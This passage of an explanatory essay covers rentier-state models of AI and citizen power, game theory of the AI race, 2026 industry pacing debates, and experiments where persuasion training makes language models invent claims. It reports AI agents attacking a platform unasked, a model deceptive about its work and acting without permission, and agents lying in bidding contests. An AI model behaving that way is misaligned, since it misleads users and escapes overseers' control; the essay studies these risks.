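The ruler keeps *k*√*g* − *g*. He keeps the most when one more unit of spending brings in exactly one more unit of tax, which happens when *k*/(2√*g*) = 1. The best amount to spend is therefore (*k*/2)².

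If *k* is 20, he spends 100, collects 200 and keeps 100. If AI takes over most of his citizens' work and *k* falls to 2, he spends 1, collects 2 and keeps 1. A tenfold fall in their productivity has led him to cut his spending on them a hundredfold.

Now suppose *k* is still 20 and the ruler also receives 10,000 from oil. He keeps 10,000 + *k*√*g* − *g*, and the best amount to spend is still 100, because the oil money arrives whatever he spends and each unit spent on schools brings in as much tax as before. Outside income alone gives him no reason to spend less on his citizens, but a fall in their productivity would give him one, even if he earned nothing from AI.

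One possible reason oil states have less democracy is that their rulers have less need to share power in exchange for taxes. Suppose people will pay taxes only if the ruler accepts a parliament, which he dislikes, and that extra money means less to him the richer he is. Let the value of his income to him be its square root, and let accepting the parliament reduce that value by 2 units. Without oil, the 100 he gains from taxes is worth 10 units to him (√100), so he accepts the parliament. With 10,000 from oil, the same 100 raises the value of his income only from 100 to about 100.5, less than the 2 he would lose, so he refuses. Oil has weakened his citizens' bargaining position, even though they are as productive as before.

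AI could give a government a new source of income and also make its citizens less productive compared with machines. Oil does not make a Saudi engineer's work less useful, but an AI system that could do her job for less money might. If AI makes most human work worthless, the danger may therefore be greater than it has been in the oil states.

That "if" matters because AI could also make workers more productive. In the baseline model of *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), which uses data from all 27 EU countries, automation raises wages while reducing labour's share of total income. Governments would then have more to gain from each worker, although their budgets would still suffer because they tax labour more heavily than capital. However, in a simplified projection by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow at first but collapse before AI can do everything.

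Irwin and colleagues quote the formula *s*/(1 + *εs*) for the most that a government can collect by taxing labour, as a share of GDP. Here *s* is labour's share of income and *ε* measures how strongly taxes reduce the labour income available to tax. If *ε* is 1, a fall in labour's share from 60 to 10 percent lowers the maximum from 37.5 percent of GDP to about 9 percent. The government would then have to raise most of its money elsewhere, even if it wanted to keep relying on taxes on labour.

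The model leaves out most of politics. A ruler who fears a revolt may spend money on people who produce nothing, and so may an elected government that wants their votes. Rulers also buy loyalty, especially from the army. These motives help explain why Gulf monarchies spend so much on citizens they hardly tax.

The model also fails to predict what happened in Saudi Arabia after the oil price fell in 2014, which shows that a ruler can need people's labour without giving them much say. According to Literary Hub's *From Lagos to Calgary, the Resource Curse Condemns Nations to Corruption*, oil made up nine-tenths of Saudi exports and 45 percent of the economy, and the government ran a deficit of almost $100 billion the following year. In 2016 Prince Mohammed bin Salman announced a plan to bring women into the workforce and build a tourism industry. The loss of outside income made the government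 more interested in its citizens' work, but it did not offer them an elected parliament in return.

### Would people let it happen?

People may resist long before governments stop needing them. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences criticises Kulveit and his co-authors for describing many ways in which one loss of influence can lead to another, but hardly any in which a loss provokes a reaction that slows or reverses the process. He calls their approach technologically deterministic, meaning that it treats technology as the main cause of social change and people largely as onlookers.

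He describes how a reaction could develop, starting with people forming a view of what AI is doing to them, which may matter more than what it is actually doing. Workers can organise against AI even if the layoffs they blame on it resulted from bad management. Unions, parties and campaigns then turn the shared grievance into strikes, laws or sabotage. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise. Others will defend the AI industry because their jobs depend on it, so the result could be a long conflict between two large blocs.

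Jedlička also doubts that the loss would be the same everywhere. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies use AI. A permanent, worldwide loss of influence would have to overcome all these differences. He also describes a "social singularity", an upheaval set off by the mere expectation of extremely advanced AI and large enough to change how AI develops. In a bank run, customers' fear of a collapse causes the collapse, but the fear raised by warnings of disempowerment might lead people to prevent it.

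Much of this criticism is fair. Kulveit and his co-authors do ask whether people would notice what was happening and stop it. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that police with advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down. But they say little about what happens between the first protests and the final defeat, though the outcome might be decided in that period.

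Their best reply is that people need leverage to resist, and displacement takes it away. Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI, but the studios still needed them. A strike by people whom AI has already replaced would cost their former employers almost nothing. The machine-breakers of the early nineteenth century did little to slow the spread of machinery in the long run, as Jedlička himself acknowledges. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, when fewer people have lost anything and the case for acting is harder to make.

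National differences may also shrink if countries that protect human jobs fall behind economically or militarily. But this pressure could take decades to overcome a bloc as rich as the European Union, so a worldwide loss looks less certain than Kulveit and his co-authors suggest. Jedlička concedes that events could follow their scenario for a long time before a sudden revolt interrupts it, and that a failed revolt might strengthen those in power. He does not estimate how likely these outcomes are, and he leaves the question of when resistance would succeed to future research.

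### Comfortable people with little to bargain with

People who live mainly from their work would lose influence in this case. In most countries that means nearly everyone, including well-paid lawyers and programmers. The power that taxpayers, like voters, have as a group would disappear. Shareholders in AI companies might keep their power for longer.

In Saudi Arabia, the influence goes to the royal family, which decides how to spend the oil money. In Drago and Laine's scenario, it goes to the governments and companies that control AI, at least until they come to depend on systems they cannot control.

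This outcome can come about without anyone intending it. Many people had good reasons to support the nationalisations of the 1970s, which recovered oil wealth from foreign companies, but the money also helped autocrats stay in power. Managers adopt AI to cut costs or improve a product, and 80,000 Hours points out that the first to do so experience it as success, which encourages their competitors to follow. Once citizens have lost their leverage, however, a ruler may find that convenient and work to keep it that way.

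Citizens begin to lose power when something else displaces their work. A government can become less dependent on its citizens while leaving them all free to work, speak and vote. Coercion may come later, and in oil states it often accompanies the oil revenue. Andersen and colleagues describe rulers who use this revenue both to keep taxes low and to buy the loyalty of armed forces that suppress dissent.

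Giving people an income would solve only part of the problem. Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge on the use of AI, collected at the point of sale. It would raise money where people use AI rather than where companies host it, so poorer countries could benefit too. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution can shift the burden from the economy to the state. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI needs little from its citizens, even though they depend heavily on the allowance it pays them.

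A remedy would have to give people something that the government cannot easily take away or do without. Drago and Laine favour technology that keeps people economically useful or lets them own AI systems. It is not obvious, however, what would keep people useful if AI became better and cheaper at nearly everything. Ownership helps only if courts will defend it against a government that tries to seize the property.

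Many oil states became more democratic when their production declined and their governments ran short of money. AI does not run out as oil does, so citizens cannot count on becoming necessary again. Norway had its parliament, courts and habit of paying taxes before the oil money arrived. Countries that expect large revenues from AI would also do better to settle who controls the money while their governments still depend on citizens' work for revenue.

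## The race among AI developers and governments

A race between AI developers can leave all of them worse off, including the one in front. AI companies compete for customers, investors and staff, and governments compete for military and economic advantage. Any of them can move faster by spending less time checking whether a new system is safe. If they all do this, they may keep the same relative positions while taking a much larger risk.

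### When going fast pays whatever the rival does

Suppose two developers each choose between going slow, which leaves time for safety work, and going fast. The numbers show how good each result is for the developer making the choice, counting both its profits and its share of any danger.

| | Rival goes slow | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Go slow** | 3 | 0 |
| **Go fast** | 4 | 1 |

A developer that goes fast gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival goes slow, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival also goes fast. Each developer therefore does better by going fast whatever the other does, but when both go fast, each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would have had if both had gone slow. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

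A promise to go slow changes nothing, since a developer that believes its rival's promise still gains a point by going fast. But suppose an inspector can verify how fast each developer is going, and a court takes 2 points from any developer that goes fast. Going fast now gives 2 points against a slow rival and −1 against a fast one, while going slow still gives 3 and 0. Going slow is now the better choice in both cases, so both developers do it, neither is penalized, and each ends up 2 points better off than in the race.

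Going fast is worth one extra point, so inspectors must catch enough offenders for the average penalty to exceed 1. If they catch only 40 percent, a penalty of 2 averages only 0.8, and both developers still race. The penalty must also apply to both developers. If one works in a country where the court has no power, it goes fast and gets 4, while the other goes slow and gets 0.

Rivals who meet repeatedly may keep a truce without a court to enforce it. Suppose each developer goes slow until the other goes fast, and then goes fast in every later round. A developer that breaks the truce gains 1 point in that round (4 instead of 3) but loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). Keeping the truce is worthwhile as long as the chance of another round always exceeds one in three. The truce requires each developer to see what the other has done, and it fails if a single breakthrough settles the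 race for good.

### When trust is enough

Suppose the other payoffs stay the same, but going fast against a slow rival now gives only 2, perhaps because the hurried system harms its own maker or customers prefer the safer product. A developer that expects its rival to go slow should then go slow too, because 3 is better than 2. One that expects its rival to go fast should still go fast, because 1 is better than 0. The game now has two equilibria, one where both developers go slow and one where both go fast. It is called a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

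A developer's best choice depends on how much it trusts its rival. If it thinks the rival will go slow with probability *q*, going slow gives 3*q* on average and going fast gives 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Going slow is better whenever *q* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, going fast is better by exactly one point for every value of *q*, so trusting the rival more doesn't change the best choice.

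The remedy therefore depends on which game the developers are in. In a stag hunt, they could escape the race by talking, publishing their plans and slowing down in small matching steps, and they would have no reason to cheat afterwards. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same measures would leave the trusting party with a payoff of 0, and only enforcement would work. Enforcement has a drawback, since someone must hold the power to inspect and punish. People who mistake a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma may create that power needlessly, or convince themselves to join a race that mutual trust would have prevented.

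Developers' statements are limited evidence of whether the race is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. A company that says it would slow down if the others did is describing a stag hunt, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma has reason to say the same thing, because it gets 4 if its rivals believe it and slow down while it does not. The warning that whoever slows down alone will lose fits both games, since the lone slow developer gets 0 in each. A developer's behavior when it is sure that everyone else has slowed down would distinguish the two games, but no AI company has yet been in that position.

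### How many teams, and how much they know

Developers can usually choose among many levels of safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice in a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

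Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the teams do not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is high, skill mostly decides the race, because a team can gain at most one point by abandoning safety. When *μ* is low, a reckless team can easily beat a more skilled one.

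Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. It also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. With *n* equal teams, those cases have probability 1/*n*, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The teams therefore choose *s* = *μ*/(*en*), where the gain equals the loss, or full safety if this value is 1 or more.

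With *μ* at 2 and enmity (*e*) at 1, two teams would be perfectly safe, but five would choose a safety level of 0.4 and face a 60 percent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity among the five teams would reduce that chance to 20 percent.

One might expect better information to help, but it increases the danger. Using the same values of *μ* and *e*, the formulas in the paper give the following chances of disaster:

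| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak can compensate by taking risks. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team chooses a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where *Δ* is its lead over the runner-up and *e* is the enmity between teams. Two very capable teams that know they are nearly level will therefore take hardly any precautions. But when enmity is low and skill counts for little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

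Adding teams usually increases the risk too. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. With *μ* at 10 and *e* at 1, the risk falls from 1.3 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five.

These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure enmity or *μ* in the real industry. The model also assumes a single race with one winner and no government involvement. Its most useful result may be the one about information, because it exposes a difficulty in arranging a slowdown. Developers need to show one another their progress to check that all are keeping to an agreement. Without an agreement, the same disclosures could lead two close rivals to conclude that being careful would risk losing the race. Armstrong and colleagues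 add that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

### Calls to slow down in 2026

The heads of several AI companies called for a slower pace in 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could catch up. He had thought this pointless in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

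His plan has three steps, and he offered to take only the first alone. In that step, Anthropic would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The second step, common limits on the speed of progress, would require the other companies in democratic countries to join. It would also need government support, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. The third step, a worldwide arrangement, would also have to include authoritarian governments.

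*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, both responded favourably. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later went further and proposed limits for the whole industry. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race* (2026), he believes that the laboratories want to slow down, but that any company doing so alone risks handing control of the technology to whoever carries on.

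A common limit on AI models requires an agreed way to measure them. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations, so lower is better. OpenAI published its own scores over time. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientific officer, welcomed the idea but objected that perplexity does not track a model's full range of abilities well and that companies can manipulate it. A limit on perplexity might also push companies to focus more on later stages of training, which can make a model more capable in other ways. Anthropic would rather compare several measures, though it has also since shared information about its perplexity scores.

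This disagreement is about whether the inspector in the prisoner's dilemma can detect improvements in a developer's models. If a developer can keep improving its models without changing its published score, the inspector will miss the improvements, and a penalty that seems large enough in theory may not deter anyone.

For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the two companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models, which had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some employees thought researchers could fix the problem, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

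That fear points to a somewhat different problem from the one Pachocki describes. If executives privately want to slow down but cannot, new rules would let them. If they care more about profits than their staff do, they may resist new rules too. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases, and Anthropic's said that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Mills's sources are anonymous, and alarmed people may be more willing to talk to a reporter, so her account is better evidence that the worry is widespread than of what executives want.

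There is more direct evidence that release schedules have constrained safety work. Görgen cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI employees warned management, months before the attack on Hugging Face, that nobody was adequately monitoring new models during testing. Management told them the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. Armstrong and his co-authors describe how a race could proceed this way, with each team trimming its precautions a little in response to the others.

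### A pledge without a penalty

The leading American companies had a chance to bind themselves together on 29 September 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House accord, the "morally binding" pledge that leaves audits to the companies' own boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a single page that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" and refers vaguely to laws that might follow. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". On the same day, OpenAI unveiled products designed to make AI more persistent and independent.

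The accord attaches no penalty to going fast. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, mentioned "consequences" for companies that broke it, but Görgen notes that he didn't say what they would be. In a prisoner's dilemma, such a pledge would not change any company's best choice. In a stag hunt, it could still help by making each signatory a little more confident that the others would cooperate, although the release of new products on the day of signing probably reduced that confidence.

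Outside evaluators would make cheating easier to discover, but discovery alone does a company little harm. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. The companies may eventually create some enforcement themselves. Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July to set up a joint standards body, which they plan to launch by early 2027. Among other duties, it would decide how companies should report incidents, but a developer that found the rules too burdensome might not join.

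Amodei now wants a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and pace the development of the most advanced models (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). This would bring American companies closer to the version of the game with a verified penalty, provided the penalties exceeded what a company could earn by breaking the law.

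### What companies have done alone

A company in the race can hold back without waiting for the others, as OpenAI did in September when it cancelled the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model could complete difficult tasks with less human help than earlier ones. However, it was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead without asking users for permission. OpenAI gave up some months of advantage from a stronger product without any promise from its competitors to hold back too.

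Releasing a model that deceives its users could also have hurt OpenAI's business, so the decision may have cost the company less than it seems. In the game, going fast against a slow rival may sometimes be worth only 2. OpenAI also did not slow its research. It turned to making future models safer, and expected them to be even more capable. The cancellation is therefore good evidence that a company can withhold a product on its own, but not that it can slow the development of AI.

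Anthropic has taken some steps towards the latter. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its share price rose by about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors were not alarmed, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

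The law that Amodei proposes would require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is willing to wait, on its own, about a sixth to a quarter as long as its chief executive thinks everyone should have to. The difference is a measure of how strongly competition holds the company back, but a rough one, because Anthropic may lengthen its own wait later and a company can propose a strict law partly to restrain its competitors.

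Amodei also believes that competition can make companies safer. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few people do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This "race to the top" would reward the careful developer and make the race more like a stag hunt. But he concedes that it works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws others into a race to superintelligence along with the race to the top. He doesn't think the safety gains justify this, because he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

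### The race between the United States and China

A US law cannot impose fines on Chinese companies, so if Chinese developers kept going at full speed, American ones could end up as the slow player that gets 0. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because of the danger that authoritarian states would build AI first. He proposes seeking cooperation with China on safety while keeping US export controls on advanced AI chips. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has ways to slow China down, and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

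Under the formula *s* = *Δ*/*e*, chip controls could either raise or lower safety. Suppose the United States leads by 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. If controls widen the lead to 0.4 without changing enmity, safety rises to 0.8. But if the lead widens to 0.4 and China sees the controls as an attempt to cripple it, raising enmity to 0.8 on both sides, safety falls to 0.5. These numbers are invented, and no one knows which effect is larger. Still, the formula suggests that chip controls will work better if the two governments also find ways to reduce mistrust.

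Governments have made a modest start. Amodei welcomes the steps the White House took in September to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can prevent one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, and it gives officials some practice in trusting each other, but it can't be used to verify how fast a laboratory is training its models. Amodei supports attempting to coordinate with authoritarian governments to the extent possible, provided the difficulty of verification is taken seriously.

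### A trap or a contest?

Some participants may not feel trapped, because they expect to win. Suppose the winner of a race gets 5 and the loser gets −3. With even odds, each developer expects 1 on average, as in the prisoner's dilemma. But a developer that thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning expects 3.4 (0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 3). That is more than the 3 it would get if both went slow, so it has no reason to sign an agreement.

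There is some evidence of such confidence. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei called for a slower one, and was preparing to sell shares while boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Amodei's worries did not lead him to delay the sale. He also argued that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice developers' commercial advantage or America's lead. An agreement that preserves the current ranking appeals to the leader. Companies further back also have reason to want the leader slowed, so Altman's and Musk's support doesn't prove that they feel trapped.

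Developers may also overestimate their chances of winning. If two developers each believe they have an 80 percent chance, at least one of them must be wrong. Both would choose to race, and together they would do worse than if they had slowed down.

The risk of a disaster weakens the case for racing, even for the likely winner. If a disaster in the example would leave everyone with −3, as badly off as a loser, the developer with an 80 percent chance of winning would prefer that both go slow once the chance of disaster exceeded about 6 percent. Much of the disagreement about racing is therefore about how dangerous the technology is. Anthropic warned prospective investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Basu reports, although companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk when they write to investors.

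The objection is stronger for governments than for companies. Leaders of competing companies have asked for common limits, and Anthropic has made some sacrifices before getting them. But President Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, according to Basu, and on the day of the accord he vowed not to "stifle" the technology. A government that wants dominance has a goal its rivals cannot share, and inspectors alone will not persuade it to give up that goal, which would concentrate power if achieved.

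### No one sets the pace

Over a few months in 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, came to want a slower race. So far, the only visible results at his own company are a few modest measures. He has more influence over AI than almost anyone, but he cannot set the pace of the field. People outside the industry have even less influence over that pace, though they share the risk.

The influence that developers and governments lose in the race may go to no one. Investors and chipmakers profit from the race, as missile manufacturers do from an arms race, but they don't control it. The exceptions are a winner that turns its lead into lasting dominance and AI systems that escape human control. Either could end up with the influence that everyone else has lost.

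Hardly anyone wants a race so fast that safety work cannot keep up, but quite a few people want to win, and some of them accept that speed in order to do so.

AI developers race without being forced to, because each fears losing customers and investors to a competitor with a better model. Governments face similar pressure, since one that falls behind may lose bargaining power abroad. This pressure affects how fast models are developed, and it can also change how they speak to users.

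A verified agreement with penalties would restore the participants' ability to choose a pace they prefer. It would restore the public's influence only if elected governments, and not just the companies, had a say in setting that pace. An agreement covering every country would need an authority to enforce it, and that authority would be powerful enough to create risks of its own.

The loss is not yet permanent, so it is not yet disempowerment. Governments could still pass the necessary laws, and the companies still employ people who can stop a training run. Amodei thinks even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If AI does more of the work of building AI before an agreement is in place, inspectors will have less time to notice a violation, and the first developer to break the rules may gain a lead too large for any later penalty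 to undo.

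## Language models trained to win over an audience

Competition can also change what AI systems write. A shop that uses a language model for its product descriptions can train the model further on the descriptions that sell best. If customers like invented details and cannot check them, the model will learn to invent more, even though nobody at the shop asked for that. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether this happens when models compete for customers, voters and social media users.

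### Three contests for approval

In the sales task, a model wrote a one-paragraph pitch for an electronic product, using its Amazon description. In the election task, it wrote a short speech based on a congressional candidate's biography. In the social media task, it turned a news article into a post meant to get likes. The instructions for all three tasks required it to stay faithful to the source.

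GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simulated the audience by playing 20 characters with short biographies. One sample biography in the paper is for Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two competing messages, commented on them and chose one. The characters never saw the description, biography or article that the messages were based on, so they could not tell an accurate claim from an invented one.

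El and Zou trained two small models that anyone can download, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two messages about the same product, the audience votes, and training makes the model more likely to write messages like the winner. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict the audience's comments, which may help it learn why a message won.

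A larger model, GPT-4o, then graded messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. It checked sales pitches for claims that could count as deceptive under US consumer law, speeches for populist language, and posts for encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts. In speeches and posts, it also counted any number that wasn't in the source as disinformation. This measure is crude, because it flags true numbers added from outside the source and misses false claims that contain no numbers. El and Zou checked 20 of the grader's verdicts on each measure by hand. They agreed with 18 on most measures, but with only 16 on encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts.

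### Small gains, and more false claims

The table gives the results for text feedback. "Contests won" is how often the audience preferred the trained model's message to one from the same model before training, so 50 percent would mean no gain. The other columns show the share of messages with each kind of harmful content before and after training.

| Task and model | Contests won | Misrepresentation or disinformation | Other harmful content |
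|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | not measured |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% | not measured |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | populism 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% | populism 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | dangerous acts 1.6% → 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% | dangerous acts 1.0% → 1.4% |

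Harmful content rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, often along with the model's success at winning over its audience. It fell only in Llama's social media posts, which became more popular while containing fewer unsupported numbers. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but won almost no extra customers.

Some of the inventions were small. After training, one pitch for a watch case advertised "soft and flexible silicone", which was not in the product description. A post about a bombing in Pakistan gave the death toll as 80 instead of 78.

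The paper's summary reports these changes as relative increases, which look dramatic when the starting rate is low. Its largest figure, a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation, means that about 49 of Qwen's 1,024 posts contained an unsupported number, up from 17. That change is clear, but the 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing could easily be noise. About 27 of Llama's pitches were judged deceptive, up from 23, and the grader's count for the untrained pitches varied between 18 and 26 when El and Zou ran it three times.

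El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation and populism rose again for both models and both training methods. But across all combinations of model, method and type of harm, harm rose in only 13 of 20 cases, compared with 18 of 20 for the original audience.

They also asked people to compare pitches from Llama before and after training with text feedback. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 judgments, or 56.2 percent, almost exactly the rate in the simulation. The survey covered only 49 products, so at the rates in the table, only one or two of the trained model's pitches would have contained a misrepresentation. The survey is good evidence that training on a simulated audience makes pitches more persuasive to people, but it provides almost no evidence about whether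 the false claims helped.

### How a false detail spreads

Training can increase dishonesty without anyone intending it. Suppose a model writes two pitches for each product, 2 percent of its pitches contain a false detail, and a pitch with a false detail beats one without 60 percent of the time. For about 3.9 percent of products (2 × 0.02 × 0.98), exactly one of the two pitches contains a false detail, and that pitch wins 60 percent of the time. Adding the rare cases where both pitches contain one, about 2.4 percent of winning pitches contain a false detail, compared with 2 percent of all pitches.

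If the model learns to write like the winners, its rate of false details rises from 2 to 2.4 percent. El and Zou stopped after one round of training, but a company could retrain its model every month on new sales figures. In this example, the rate would reach 11 percent after ten rounds and 46 percent after twenty. If customers were indifferent to the false details, the rate would stay at 2 percent.

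A rival that kept false details out of its pitches would win only 40 percent of contests against pitches that included them. Its managers would see that their descriptions sold less than those of other shops, but they might not know why. The obvious response would be to train their own model on what sells.

### *Meditations on Moloch*

El and Zou named their result after *Meditations on Moloch*, a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander uses the name of Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, for competition that makes people sacrifice things they value. When people compete for one thing, he argues, someone eventually finds an advantage in giving up something else. Others have to do the same or drop out, until everyone ranks about where they did before and the thing they gave up is gone. He lists four things that hold this back: spare resources, physical limits,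 the fact that businesses and politicians often succeed by giving people what they want, and coordination. He expects technology to weaken the first three, leaving coordination as the only lasting protection.

One of his examples is a prisoner's dilemma among 1,000 fish farms on a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so none of them earns anything. If all of them paid $300 a month for a filter, each would earn $700, but a farm that filters alone pays $300 to save itself $1.

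*Moloch Hasn't Won*, a reply to the essay, objects that the world does not look like this. Alexander had imagined coffee growers adopting a pesticide that raised their yields but secretly made customers ill, yet real coffee is not routinely poisonous. The argument works under perfect competition, where many sellers offer identical goods and none can survive the slightest disadvantage, but few real markets are like that. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* adds that people usually deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and that few are wholly selfish.

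This is a strong objection to the idea that competition destroys everything people value. But coffee is safe partly because of food inspectors, lawsuits and companies' fear of losing customers, and El and Zou's simulation had none of these. Its sellers could not get a bad reputation, and its buyers never found out that a case was not silicone. The experiment therefore shows what competition may do where such protections are missing or weak, but not how often that happens in real shops.

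### Later experiments

The models in *Moloch's Bargain* were small even when the paper appeared, so the same training might affect today's best models differently. Experiments from 2026 have found the same tendency under other conditions, but they have not settled whether the best models respond differently.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used records of criminal trials held in London between 1674 and 1913. A small model acted as prosecutor and tried to persuade an AI juror to convict. It had a fixed list of evidence, so invented claims were easy to spot. The only substantial reward was for how far the juror's belief moved. With a sceptical juror, training increased the shift the smallest model produced from 49 to 86 percentage points, and increased its invented claims from about one per trial to more than six.

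The prosecutor had no rival, so rewarding persuasion was enough to produce the fabrications. Competition matters because it gives companies a reason to train models this way and makes it hard for them to stop. Wei and colleagues also found that logical arguments, like misrepresentation, were associated with large shifts in the juror's belief. The reward did not distinguish between the two, so training could favour whichever was easier to learn.

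Some of the inventions may have been mistakes, since the models became worse during training at recognising that their claims had no basis in the evidence. But teaching them to detect false claims did not reliably make them more honest. Combining guidance on acceptable methods of persuasion with a penalty for unacceptable ones worked best.

Models can also invent product features to win customers without special training. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, gave AI merchants only some of a product's true features and showed them their rivals' listings. Under competitive pressure, the merchants made up features in 63 to 80 percent of their listings, even when told to be honest.

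In the bidding contests described in *Evolving Deception* (2026), AI agents deceived by default. Explicit permission to deceive led them to lie more but did not help them win. One group of models won 80 percent of its contests without permission and 66 percent with it. A competitive market may therefore limit the most blatant lies while still rewarding moderate ones.

### Buyers who get what they chose but not what they wanted

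Buyers, voters and readers lose influence when they choose based on false claims. A woman who wants a silicone case may pick one described as silicone and receive a plastic one. She still decides which seller gets her money, but what she receives depends less on what she wanted. Honest sellers lose some influence too, because they make fewer sales if they insist on accurate descriptions, and they cannot stop other shops from misleading people.

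The first seller whose model exaggerates gains customers, but the advantage fades when rivals' models learn to do the same. After that, no seller controls how honest the market is. In an election, by contrast, a candidate who wins with false claims holds power until the next vote.

Few sellers would choose a market where nobody can believe a product description. But some would be happy to lie, and this kind of training makes that easier because they can let a model learn which lies sell without telling it to lie.

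Nobody coerces the buyers, and sellers have not replaced them because sellers still need buyers' money. The loss is also reversible for now, since a company can retrain its model and people can still consult independent reviews and news reports. The loss would become disempowerment if people no longer had reliable ways to find out that a claim was false.

### What would make honesty pay

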